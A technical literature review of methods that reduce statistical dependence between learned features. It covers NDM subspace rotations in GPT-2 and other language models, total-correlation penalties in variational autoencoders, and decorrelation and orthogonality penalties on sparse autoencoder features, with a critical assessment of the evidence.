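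Most of the errors came from local minima, which are rotations that no small change improves even though a better rotation exists. In the toy experiments, Huang and Hahn helped NDM escape these minima by randomly mixing pairs of blocks with large losses, but this worked less well in larger networks. It did not help in preliminary tests on language models.

In the toy model, the assumption of orthogonal groups failed when each group was inactive on 75% of inputs instead of 25%. The groups then occurred together less often, and their directions began to overlap. Concepts that are absent from most text may therefore not have orthogonal subspaces of their own.

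### Tests on known circuits in GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on the language model GPT-2 Small, using two circuits that other researchers had already worked out. One completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

They tested the subspaces by activation patching. For example, they ran the model on the sentence about Mary and John, but replaced one block of an activation with its value from a sentence where the two names were swapped. They then measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell. If a single block holds the information that differs between the two sentences, patching that block should have a large effect and patching the others almost none.

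The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated the effects are. It is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 if one block has the entire effect. Huang and Hahn calculated it for the raw effects, the effects per dimension and the effects per unit of variance, so that one huge block couldn't get a high score just by containing everything. The table gives the average of the three for each test.

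| Information changed | Random rotation | Clustered autoencoder features | NDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Position of the subject, layer 6 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Position of the subject, layer 8 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Name of the subject, layer 8 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

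In the test on years, one block of 64 dimensions lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, and the next most important block lowered it by 5. NDM's advantage over clustered sparse-autoencoder features was small in layer 8, where the clusters had higher coefficients for the raw effects. The better of two PCA baselines averaged only 0.38. PCA removes the correlations between blocks, so decorrelation alone does not explain NDM's result. Huang and Hahn did not test ICA followed by grouping, which would have been a useful baseline given its record in independent subspace analysis.

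The figure of 0.71 is somewhat optimistic because Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings on the same tests. The 24 combinations they tried averaged 0.63 and ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. They also chose the best of 13 settings for the clustered features, which averaged 0.45. Selection can't account for the whole difference, since 22 of the 24 NDM settings scored above the best clustered result. With activations from OpenWebText instead of the MiniPile collection, the best average fell to 0.61.

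Estimated mutual information between blocks was also clearly lower in all four layers than between same-sized blocks of the original axes. This agrees with the total correlation interpretation, but it is indirect evidence. The estimates cover only pairs of blocks, some with more than 100 dimensions, and come from the same estimator NDM uses to decide which blocks to merge.

A known weakness of patching is that it can create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, which may change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Huang and Hahn argue that this is unlikely with NDM, because the values of nearly independent blocks can combine freely. Their argument depends on how strong the evidence is that the blocks are nearly independent.

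### What the blocks respond to

To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn took its value at one token and searched about 1.2 million stored activations for those whose values in the same block pointed in a similar direction. They then looked for what the matching texts had in common. In layer 4, one block usually held the current token, another the previous token, a third the position in the text and a fourth the topic. These roles were mostly consistent across inputs, so a few examples were often enough to understand a whole block.

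Two of the 11 blocks in layer 4 and four of the 13 in layer 9 had no clear meaning. All six had 32 dimensions, the smallest block size. Huang and Hahn note that the unclear blocks in layer 9 tended to be quite independent of the others, so low dependence did not make them easy to interpret. A block without a clear meaning can still have a function. One block in layer 8 had nearly all its activations pointing the same way, like an unexplained block in layer 4, but it had the largest effect in the test on the subject's position.

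Huang and Hahn made these interpretations themselves. They did not ask independent judges to compare NDM's blocks with random ones, so the patching tests are stronger evidence that the blocks are meaningful.

### Separating memory from context in larger models

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that contradict what the models have learned. One prompt includes the claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model later has to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". It can answer "Physics" from memory or copy "Literature" from the context.

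They made two altered versions of each prompt. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name removes the basis for answering from memory. Replacing only the first mention breaks the link to the false statement but leaves the second mention recognisable. They then patched in values from each altered prompt, one block at a time, at every token.

Qwen originally answered from context about 60% of the time. Patching in a 256-dimensional block from the prompt with two invented names raised this to 100%. Patching in the same block from the other prompt did not change how often Qwen answered from memory. A different, 64-dimensional block affected only the use of context. Gemma also had blocks that strongly affected one kind of answer and barely affected the other. In the baseline partitions, blocks that affected one kind tended to affect the other as well.

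These results suggest that NDM can separate two mechanisms in larger models, although nobody knows the full circuits involved. A block might carry information the model uses for recall, such as the person's identity, instead of the remembered fact. Huang and Hahn also tried several settings on each model and reported the best.

In the Qwen baselines, cutting the original axes into blocks already gave many blocks with low estimated mutual information, but the blocks' effects on the two kinds of answer still tended to be correlated. Low pairwise dependence was apparently not enough to separate the mechanisms.

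### Coarse blocks and related concepts

NDM started with blocks of at least 32 dimensions and never split them. A variable with few possible values, such as sentiment, may need only a few dimensions, so it would probably share a block with other variables. Huang and Hahn suggest starting with smaller blocks. They also tried repeatedly splitting the space instead of merging blocks, but this took longer and did not give better results in preliminary tests.

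The merging rule also keeps strongly related concepts together. Huang and Hahn chose not to test whether NDM separates a city's country from its continent, because the two have high mutual information and the method might merge them. Merging makes the blocks less dependent on each other, but a researcher who wants to study or change just one of the merged concepts would still have to find it within the block.

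NDM is also limited to orthogonal subspaces. Independent subspace analysis whitens the data, which makes independent subspaces orthogonal even if they were not before. NDM rotates the original activations instead, so it can fully separate independent subspaces only if they are already orthogonal.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) provide evidence on how much this restriction matters. They trained recurrent networks on several cognitive tasks and used task labels to find a separate subspace for each of two tasks. Their score is high if removing either subspace harms its own task but not the other. In networks with tanh activations, choosing sets of neurons scored 0.00, rotation scored 0.37, and linear maps that allow other angles scored 0.47. In networks with softplus activations, a smooth version of the ReLU, rotation did slightly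 better than the more flexible maps, at 0.73 against 0.70. Whether requiring right angles lowers the score therefore seems to depend on the network.

### Related work in 2026

Huang and Hahn presented NDM at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. A literature search in December 2026 found no independent replication, but several groups have studied subspaces in other ways.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) supports the idea behind NDM. The researchers trained transformers on artificial sequences produced by several independent processes. They found the subspace for each process by varying that process while holding the others fixed, then applying PCA to the activations. The transformers represented the processes in orthogonal subspaces. Natural text doesn't come from a clean set of independent processes, so this is better evidence about what transformers can learn than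 about the structure of a real language model.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) question whether one set of subspaces should apply to a whole layer. Their method divides activation space into up to 32,000 Gaussian regions, each with its own centre and ten-dimensional subspace. For example, a region might cover films, and directions within it might separate genres. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the method was better than large sparse autoencoders at locating the parts of an activation that affect a given behaviour. In most settings, moving activations towards a region's centre also steered the models' output better than using autoencoder features.

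Fel, Kowal and Byun, of the interpretability company Goodfire, developed block-sparse featurizers, which represent each activation with a few multidimensional blocks. They found that most concepts in the vision models they studied had several dimensions. For example, the concept "tree" varies in size, species and season.

The last two methods find useful subspaces without aiming to minimise total correlation. To measure how much independence itself helps, researchers could compare rotations of the same layer that have equal block sizes but different total correlation, and test whether the less dependent blocks are easier to interpret.

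## Penalising total correlation in variational autoencoders

Unlike ICA and NDM, which look for better axes in a trained network, a penalty on total correlation acts during training. Researchers first studied such penalties in variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative models that in these experiments usually had about ten latents and learned from simple images. Most of the images had known factors, such as the size and position of a shape, so researchers could check whether the latents were disentangled, meaning that each one followed a single factor.

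### The training objective and its three parts

A VAE consists of two networks. The encoder turns an input x into a Gaussian distribution for each latent, with a mean and a variance that depend on x. The model draws a code z from these distributions, and the decoder tries to reconstruct x from it. Training maximises the average over the dataset of

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution q(z|x) and a fixed prior p(z), usually a set of independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. An early variant, the β-VAE, multiplies this term by a number β greater than 1. It often gave better disentangled latents but worse reconstructions.

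Two papers from 2018 explained why: Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. Let q(z) be the average of q(z|x) over the dataset, which is the distribution of codes for the dataset as a whole, and let q(zⱼ) be the distribution of latent j alone. Since the prior treats the latents as independent, the logarithm inside the divergence splits into three:

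log [q(z|x)/p(z)] = log [q(z|x)/q(z)] + log [q(z)/∏q(zⱼ)] + Σ log [q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ)].

The added factors q(z) and ∏q(zⱼ) cancel, so the equation holds for every code. Averaging over inputs and codes gives

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The KL term in the β-VAE objective, averaged over the data, is the sum of three parts: the information the code carries about the input, the total correlation of the latents, and the mismatch between each latent's distribution and its prior. Raising β penalises all three more heavily. The penalty on total correlation encourages independent latents, but the penalty on information harms reconstruction.

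For example, suppose the input is a single Gaussian number with variance 1. Two latents each record it, scaled down slightly, with separate noise of variance 0.1, so that each latent also has variance 1. The average divergence is 2.30 nats, made up of 1.47 nats of information, 0.83 nats of total correlation and no mismatch. A single latent with less noise could carry the same 1.47 nats with no total correlation, so even an ordinary VAE penalises duplicate latents. Multiplying only the total correlation by 6 raises the penalty for the duplicate from 0.83 to 5.0 nats, without penalising information more heavily.

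### Estimating the penalty during training

The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues gives total correlation a weight of β and leaves the other two parts at 1. They also tried removing the penalty on information, but doing so made no significant difference.

The difficulty is that q(z) depends on every input in the dataset. For a dataset of N inputs and a batch of M, Chen and colleagues estimate the density at a code z as

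q(z) ≈ (1/NM) Σ q(z|xₘ),

where the sum runs over the batch. They do the same for each latent separately, then average the difference of the logarithms. The method needs no extra network, but the weights in the sum add up to only 1/N, so the estimated densities are too low.

The estimate of total correlation can be far too high. If ten latents ignore the input completely, their true total correlation is zero, but using the same weights for the joint and separate densities gives an estimate of 9 ln N for a dataset of N images, or about 122 nats for 737,280 images. A constant error doesn't affect the gradient, so the penalty can still work, but the value reported during training is not a usable measurement of total correlation.

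*A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more accurate estimate. It gives the input that produced z its true weight of 1/N and divides the remaining weight equally among the rest of the batch. This makes the estimated density unbiased, and the estimated total correlation is correctly zero when the latents ignore the input. The estimate also has lower variance than an unbiased alternative from Chen and colleagues.

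FactorVAE, the method of Kim and Mnih, has the same objective as β-TCVAE but estimates total correlation with a second network, the discriminator:

1. Encode a batch of inputs and draw a code for each.
2. Encode another batch and shuffle each latent separately across it, which breaks the dependence between latents.
3. Train the discriminator to output the probability D(z) that a code is real and not shuffled.
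4. Estimate total correlation as the average of log [D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over real codes, and train the VAE to reduce it.

With equal numbers of real and shuffled codes, the best possible discriminator gives D/(1 − D) = q(z)/∏q(zⱼ), so the average in step 4 equals the total correlation. In practice, the discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training, and a heavier penalty lowered it further.

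Kim and Mnih warn that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement, even when the true factors are independent. If only one latent carries information, total correlation is zero, but that latent may mix several factors. Comparisons between methods therefore have to account for reconstruction error.

### CorEx: explaining the dependence in the data

Correlation explanation (CorEx) also uses total correlation, but applies it to the data instead of the latents. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, look for latents Y that leave as little dependence as possible between the observed variables X once Y is known. This amounts to making the reduction

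TC(X) − TC(X|Y)

as large as possible, where the second term is the average total correlation of X for fixed values of Y. In the half-code corpus from the section on choosing features, a thousand features had a total correlation of about 51 bits, all because they fired only on code. A single latent for "this text is code" would explain all 51 bits. A penalty on the total correlation of the latents would give no reason to learn it, since one latent alone always has a total correlation of zero.

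*Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (2017), an overview of CorEx, reports that the method recovered the "big five" personality traits perfectly from survey answers, where other methods failed. It also grouped share prices by industry, and its gene clusters matched known biology four times as strongly as those from standard methods. These groups are meaningful because their members depend on one another. If a network's features follow related concepts, explaining the dependence between them may be more useful than removing it.

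### Early results on simple images

The most common test was dSprites, a set of 737,280 small black-and-white images. It has one image for each combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, so the factors are exactly independent.

Kim and Mnih scored disentanglement by holding one factor fixed while the others varied, and finding the latent that varied least. A simple classifier then predicted the fixed factor from that latent alone. At about the same reconstruction error, the best average score was 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE. Neither method reliably captured shape. On a dataset of coloured 3D scenes, the best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570).

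They designed this score because an earlier one gave a perfect result to a β-VAE that ignored orientation. The classifier could identify orientation by elimination, since it was the only factor that could be held fixed while all the latents still varied.

Chen and colleagues introduced another score, the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, it subtracts the second-highest mutual information between a latent and the factor from the highest, then divides the difference by the factor's entropy. MIG is the average of these gaps over all factors. It is 1 if each factor can be read perfectly from one latent and no other latent carries information about it. If two latents tie for the most information about a factor, the gap for that factor is zero.

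β-TCVAE had higher MIG scores than β-VAE on dSprites and on a set of artificial 3D faces. Across different values of β, models with lower total correlation also had higher scores. But each point in this comparison was an average over 40 random starts, which hides the differences between runs. The better half of the β-TCVAE runs scored fairly high, while some in the other half did badly.

### Why independence cannot identify the factors

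Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method is guaranteed to find the true factors from the data alone. They showed that if a model has two or more independent continuous latents, each following one true factor, there are infinitely many ways to replace them with new latents that have the same joint distribution but each depend on all the old ones. The proof uses the Gaussian rotation map from the section on meaning.

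If the decoder undoes the map before generating an image, the new model produces the same images with the same probabilities. Both models fit the data equally well, and both have a total correlation of zero. A method that uses only the images has no basis for choosing between them.

The theorem does not rule out success in practice. A particular network design or training procedure may favour one solution, and real data may have structure that makes this solution the right one. Locatello and colleagues conclude that researchers have to state and test these assumptions, because independence alone cannot identify the right solution.

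### More than 12,000 models

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" then tested how well existing methods worked by training six kinds of VAE on seven image datasets. Each method was trained on each dataset with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. Three of the methods were β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise correlations between latents, and AnnealedVAE gradually lets the code carry more information. All the models had ten latents and the same network design.

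#### Sampled latents and mean latents

Each latent in a VAE can be represented by a random sample from the encoder's Gaussian or by the Gaussian's mean. The FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalties apply to the samples, but researchers usually interpret the means. Locatello and colleagues measured the total correlation of both, using the Gaussian formula on 10,000 images per model. With ten latents and this many images, chance correlations bias the estimate by only about 0.002 nats, but the formula can miss dependence that doesn't appear as correlation.

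As the penalty became stronger, the total correlation of the samples generally fell, but that of the means generally rose. The rise was substantial for β-VAE and β-TCVAE and smaller for FactorVAE. DIP-VAE-I kept the means nearly uncorrelated, as expected from a method that penalises their correlations directly.

The pair of duplicate latents from earlier shows how the total correlation of the samples can differ from that of the means. With noise of variance 0.1, the samples have a correlation of 0.9 and a total correlation of 0.83 nats. If the noise variance rises to 0.9 and the signal shrinks to keep the total variance at 1, the samples' correlation falls to 0.1 and their total correlation to 0.005 nats. But the two means are still exact copies, so their total correlation is infinite in both cases. A model can therefore reduce the penalty by adding noise, even if its latents still encode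 the same thing.

#### Random seeds mattered more than the method

On average, the choice among the six methods explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed, and no method was consistently best.

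The figures behind these averages differ widely between datasets. The method explained 1% of the variance in one of the scores on images of cars, but 89% of the variance in the same score on dSprites shapes placed over patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*.

If seeds matter so much, researchers need a way to pick out the good runs without labels. Total correlation did not provide one, because its rank correlation with the disentanglement scores showed no clear pattern across datasets. Reconstruction error and the training objective did no better. This is consistent with the earlier finding of Chen and colleagues, because they averaged over seeds and compared values of β within one method. Total correlation can follow the average score in that setting without helping to choose a single model.

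Copying settings from one dataset to another also helped little. Settings chosen on one dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen model on a different dataset in 59.3% of trials when the same score was used on both, and in 54.9% when the scores differed.

#### Little evidence of practical benefits

Locatello and colleagues tested the idea that disentangled latents make it possible to learn new tasks from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from the latents, and compared their accuracy after training on 100 and on 10,000 examples. Higher disentanglement scores were not reliably associated with a smaller gap between the two accuracies. They also found too little evidence to conclude that lower total correlation improved the classifiers' accuracy.

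Since few of the models were well disentangled, the experiment can't show whether perfectly disentangled latents would be useful. It also used only images, most of them synthetic, with a small number of independent factors. It did not test whether people found the latents easier to understand.

### When the true factors are correlated

Independent factors are rare outside artificial datasets. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of body height and foot length. People can easily imagine one changing without the other, but tall people usually have longer feet.

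Suppose height and foot length are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. Latents that encode them separately have a total correlation of 0.83 nats. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated and therefore independent, so latents that encode those have a total correlation of zero. The sum represents overall size, and the difference represents how large the feet are for the person's height. A penalty on total correlation favours this second pair, even though each of its latents mixes height and foot length.

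Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that if the latents are independent under the prior but the true factors are dependent, a model can match the data distribution exactly only if its latents mix the factors. A disentangled model would combine the factors independently, so it would generate tall people with tiny feet too often.

They tested this with 4,260 models, using the same six methods on images where one pair of factors was correlated. In one test, an object's size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle, and even the best-scoring of 180 models mixed the two. One of its latents followed the line along which size and angle varied together, and another followed the smaller variation across that line, much like the sum and difference of height and foot length.

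Weaker dependence does less harm. Chen and colleagues trained β-TCVAE on faces whose two pose angles were dependent, but the most common combination of angles was only four times as common as the rarest. The model could still separate the angles, though less often than when they were independent.

Träuble and colleagues found two remedies, both of which supply information that independence can't provide. A few labels were enough to separate mixed latents after training. Training on pairs of images that differ in only a few factors also helped, even when the pairs weren't labelled with the factors that had changed.

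### Requiring only that all combinations are possible

Another response is to weaken the penalty. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) requires only that every combination of latent values be possible, however rare, a condition called factorised support. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so animal and background are dependent, but a cow can stand on sand.

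The criterion can identify the right axes in cases where independence can't. Suppose that two correlated factors fill a square of side 1, leaving no part of it empty. When the axes run along the sides of the square, every combination of values occurs. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the ranges of the new coordinates define a larger square with empty corners, each 0.5 from the nearest possible point.

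For each pair of latents, the method combines every value of the first in a batch with every value of the second, and finds the distance from each combination to the nearest real code. The largest distance is the penalty for that pair. The objective also includes reconstruction, since otherwise the model could reduce all distances to zero by giving every input the same code.

Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on three benchmarks with various correlations between factors. Adding the penalty improved a standard disentanglement score by up to 61% over existing methods, and improved classification by up to 28% when the correlations changed between training and testing.

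Many features of language models don't meet even this weaker condition. A "Labrador" feature can't be on when the "dog" feature is off, and features for different days of the week rarely occur on the same token. Sparse latents also cause a practical problem, because the penalty would treat a combination that is merely rare as impossible. If two independent latents each fire on 1 token in 256, both fire in about 5% of batches of 64 tokens, but in nearly all of those batches they never fire on the same token.

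### Penalising dependence only between groups

Two papers from 2025 instead allow dependence within groups of latents. Li and colleagues' partially disentangled VAE penalises only the total correlation between groups. It is an ordinary VAE when there is a single group, and it has the same penalty as β-TCVAE when each group contains one latent. Grouping latents in this way is the VAE counterpart of splitting activation space into subspaces.

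The first test used artificial data with three independent pairs of latents. All the methods reconstructed the data about equally well, but the grouped model recovered the true latents most accurately. It had the advantage of being set up in advance with its latents in pairs.

A second test used 805 images of a square whose horizontal and vertical positions were dependent, because the square never appeared in some parts of the image. The square's size was independent of its position. The grouped model put position in one group and size in the other, while β-TCVAE mixed position and size.

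On photographs of celebrities, the researchers compared 12 separate latents with 12 latents split into six groups of two or four groups of three. With separate latents, one latent controlled the background colour and could produce only colours along a narrow line. Groups of two or three latents produced a much wider range. The researchers judged these results by looking at the images, and the true grouping was unknown.

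Li and colleagues also point out that statistical groups may not match the concepts people use. If men and women in the photographs tend to have different backgrounds, gender and background colour may end up in the same group, although people can easily tell them apart. NDM's merged blocks have the same limitation.

Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Granularity*, arrived at essentially the same penalty and trained more than 100,000 models to study how group size affects the results. As network size increased, the group size that gave the best training objective first fell and then rose. With a suitable group size, the objective was nearly always better than for β-TCVAE, except in some settings on dSprites.

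The grouped models also had higher average MIG scores than the standard methods, but their scores varied more. Chen, Xiang and Wang attribute the greater variation to the range of group sizes they used. Group size is therefore another setting to choose, and the selection problem that Locatello and colleagues described applies to it when the data has no labels.

### What the results mean for large models

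The numbers themselves don't carry over to language models. A gain from 0.73 to 0.82 on dSprites comes from a dataset with five independent factors, all of them labelled. Text has no agreed list of factors, and its concepts are often strongly dependent. The scores also measure how well latents match the labels, not how well people understand them. (The section on testing interpretability covers a study with human participants that includes a β-TCVAE.)

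The impossibility theorem doesn't apply directly to sparse autoencoders with linear decoders, but the experiments of Nelson and colleagues showed that random seeds are still a concern. A study of a penalty should therefore compare models trained with and without it, using several seeds for each, at similar reconstruction error.

Samples and means can differ in total correlation. In any model that adds noise during training, total correlation should therefore be measured on the values that people will interpret, which may not be the ones that the penalty acts on.

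The training-time estimators would need changes too. The minibatch formulas require a known probability distribution for each input's code, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder produces a single fixed code. A discriminator needs only examples of codes, so it could work in principle. But if exactly 64 of 16,384 latents are active on every token, shuffling changes the number of active latents in about 95% of cases. The discriminator could recognise those shuffled codes by counting active latents, without learning which concepts occur together.

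## Penalising dependence between features of language models

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that added an explicit total correlation penalty to a language model's features and then measured how interpretable they were. Researchers have instead penalised related quantities, such as the entropies of single latents or the overlap between latents' directions. These penalties lower different kinds of dependence, and some can raise total correlation.

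### The entropies of single latents

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, used the penalty closest to total correlation. Every latent in their autoencoder is either 0 or 1. The loss adds two terms to the reconstruction error, the sum of the latents' separate entropies and the sum of the absolute covariances between all pairs of latents. Both terms are computed over a batch of 512 activations.

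The sum of the separate entropies equals the joint entropy plus the total correlation, so the first term penalises both. The autoencoder can reduce that term by making latents less dependent, but also by making them carry less information. The covariance term penalises only dependence between pairs.

In a test on artificial data, each input was a sum of directions, with r independent coin flips deciding which directions to include. The data therefore had an entropy of r bits. With the two penalties, the latents' separate entropies added up to about r bits, and without them the total was clearly higher. A code that reconstructs the data needs a joint entropy of at least r bits, so the total correlation of the penalised latents must have been close to zero. However, unlike text, these inputs were made of independent parts.

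Cho and colleagues report that, on language models, the method avoided latents that fire on very many inputs and found more interpretable features than the autoencoders they compared it with. The method changes the latents' form and firing rates as well as their dependence, so lower dependence may not be the cause of these results.

### Correlations between activations

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, penalised correlation while training language models on preferences, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They added the loss

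L = ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

to a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), with a weight of 0.0001. Here z contains normalised activations from one layer, I is the identity matrix, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices' entries. They call the combined method DecPO.

GPT-3.5 judged whether the models' answers met the criteria for each of three tasks. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers with DPO and then with DecPO.

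| Model | Toxicity | Reframing negative thoughts | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.0 → 56.0 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 11.1 → 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 30.0 → 43.0 | 69.5 → 75.8 | 68.0 → 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56.0 → 57.0 | 78.3 → 84.2 | 13.3 → 17.8 |

DecPO did better in all nine comparisons, although the results depended strongly on which layer the penalty acted on. These scores measure the models' behaviour and don't show how interpretable their neurons are.

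The evidence on interpretability is partly circular. Yan and colleagues use decorrelation as a proxy for monosemanticity, the property that each neuron responds to a single concept. Training against correlation raises this score whether or not the neurons become easier to understand. Yan and colleagues also list the words most closely linked to prominent neurons. In one model, these were mostly word fragments in the early layers and words such as "killed" and "destroyed" in the last. But all the lists come from models trained with the penalty, so they don't show what the penalty changed.

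The proxy also compares inputs instead of neurons, because it is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs. Suppose four neurons have the values (1, 1, 0, 0) on half of all inputs and (0, 0, 1, 1) on the other half. The two activations are at right angles, so they count as fully decorrelated. But each neuron determines the other three, so the neurons' total correlation is 3 bits.

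### Overlap between decoder directions

In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) penalised sparse autoencoders for having latents with similar directions. Comparing all 65,536 latents with one another at every training step would have been too slow, so at each step they split the latents at random into eight chunks. For each latent, they found the largest cosine similarity with any other latent in its chunk. The penalty was the average of the squares of these values, with a weight of 0.25. A latent therefore shared a chunk with its closest neighbour about once every eight steps.

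On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 70 active latents per token, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% compared with the standard BatchTopK design. Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one does. OrtSAE also reduced composition, in which a single latent represents a combination such as "red square", by 15%. Results were similar for layer 20 of two models.

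| Measure | Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE | Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK | Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity to closest latent | 0.354 | 0.112 | 0.327 | 0.107 |
| Absorption | 0.220 | 0.095 | 0.148 | 0.070 |
| Composition | 0.490 | 0.340 | 0.461 | 0.316 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.843 | 0.836 | 0.769 | 0.762 |

The fall in absorption is the stronger result, because absorption is measured from when latents fire. The composition score measures how well a smaller autoencoder can rebuild the latents' directions from shared parts. The penalty pushes these directions apart, which leaves fewer shared parts, so it would probably lower the score even if the latents were no easier to understand.

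Korznikov and colleagues also report 9% more distinct features, meaning that 9% of OrtSAE's latents had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every BatchTopK latent, compared with 1.5% for BatchTopK. This is weak evidence that OrtSAE found new concepts, because a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would almost always pass the same test.

OrtSAE's automated interpretability scores were about the same as those of the standard designs, but it scored 6% higher on a test of removing spurious correlations, such as the link between gender and profession. However, Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a later audit that advises against using this test. In the audit, a perfect set of features ranked below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders on the test.

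#### Why orthogonal latents can still fire together

The orthogonality penalty depends only on the decoder's directions, not on when the latents fire. Reducing absorption can make latents more dependent. In the earlier example, an absorbing "labrador" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the "dog" direction, so OrtSAE's penalty discourages this absorption. If "labrador" then represents only what is specific to labradors, the "dog" latent has to fire on labradors too. This raises the mutual information between the two latents about 500-fold. OrtSAE's main success, reducing absorption, may therefore have increased total correlation. A total correlation penalty would push towards absorption.

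Other papers also target the directions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared overlaps between all pairs of latents. *C²R* (2026), which encourages consistency across samples, reports directions slightly less similar to one another than OrtSAE's. Neither penalty acts directly on how often latents fire together.

*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes an attempt to separate a bias towards translated text from the other information in a language model's activations. Orthogonality alone left much of the bias in place. The researchers penalised covariance instead, because they considered estimators such as MINE and CLUB too unstable or computationally demanding for such large activations.

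*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes the training data instead of penalising the latents. Masking some tokens changes the activations of the tokens around them, which makes features that usually occur together do so less often. The masking reduced absorption. The latents can still depend on each other on ordinary text, so the method discourages shortcuts without requiring related concepts to be independent.

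### Latents that a smaller dictionary can rebuild

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalises latents whose directions a second, smaller autoencoder can rebuild. An "Einstein" latent, for example, might be a combination of "scientist", "German" and "famous person". If wᵢ is the direction of latent i and ŵᵢ is the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the penalty for that latent is

exp(−‖wᵢ − ŵᵢ‖²/σ²).

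It is close to 1 when the reconstruction is good and falls towards 0 as the reconstruction gets worse, at a rate set by σ². Training alternates between ten steps for the main autoencoder and five for the smaller one, which learns to rebuild the new directions.

Levinson trained autoencoders with 20,480 latents on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, and gave the smaller autoencoder 1,800 latents. To measure how often latents fired together, he averaged the absolute phi coefficient over all pairs of latents. The table compares four of the nine settings with an autoencoder trained alone.

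| Weight | σ² | Change in reconstruction error | Change in mean absolute phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | +1.8% | −3.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | +9.3% | −7.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | +13.1% | +3.8% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | +19.6% | +2.8% |

The strongest penalty made latents fire together more. Levinson suggests that the penalty forced the latents' directions apart even where their similarity reflected real structure in the data. Penalising similarity between directions is therefore an unreliable way to control how latents fire.

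The best setting lowered mean absolute phi by 7.5%, from 0.00227 to 0.00210. But four other autoencoders trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215, with little variation, and the reduction from that average is only about 2.3%. The run that gave 0.00227 may have been unusual, or Levinson may have measured the other four differently. He also chose the setting partly because it had the lowest phi, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would in a new experiment.

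#### Interpretability improved slightly

The interpretability test was separate from this choice. A language model described each latent, and a judge used the description to tell real examples from altered ones. A score of 0 means the judge did no better than chance, and 1 means it got every answer right. With the penalty, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, or 7.6%. When Levinson matched latents between the two autoencoders, the latent from the penalised one scored higher in 51.6% of pairs, so the typical change was small.

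With the penalty, some latents split into ones with clearer meanings. For example, the unpenalised autoencoder had one latent that responded to "too" in both "too hot" and "me too", while the penalised autoencoder had a separate latent for each use. But the new latents scored 0.681 and 0.174, compared with 0.727 for the original, so dividing meanings more sensibly doesn't always raise the score.

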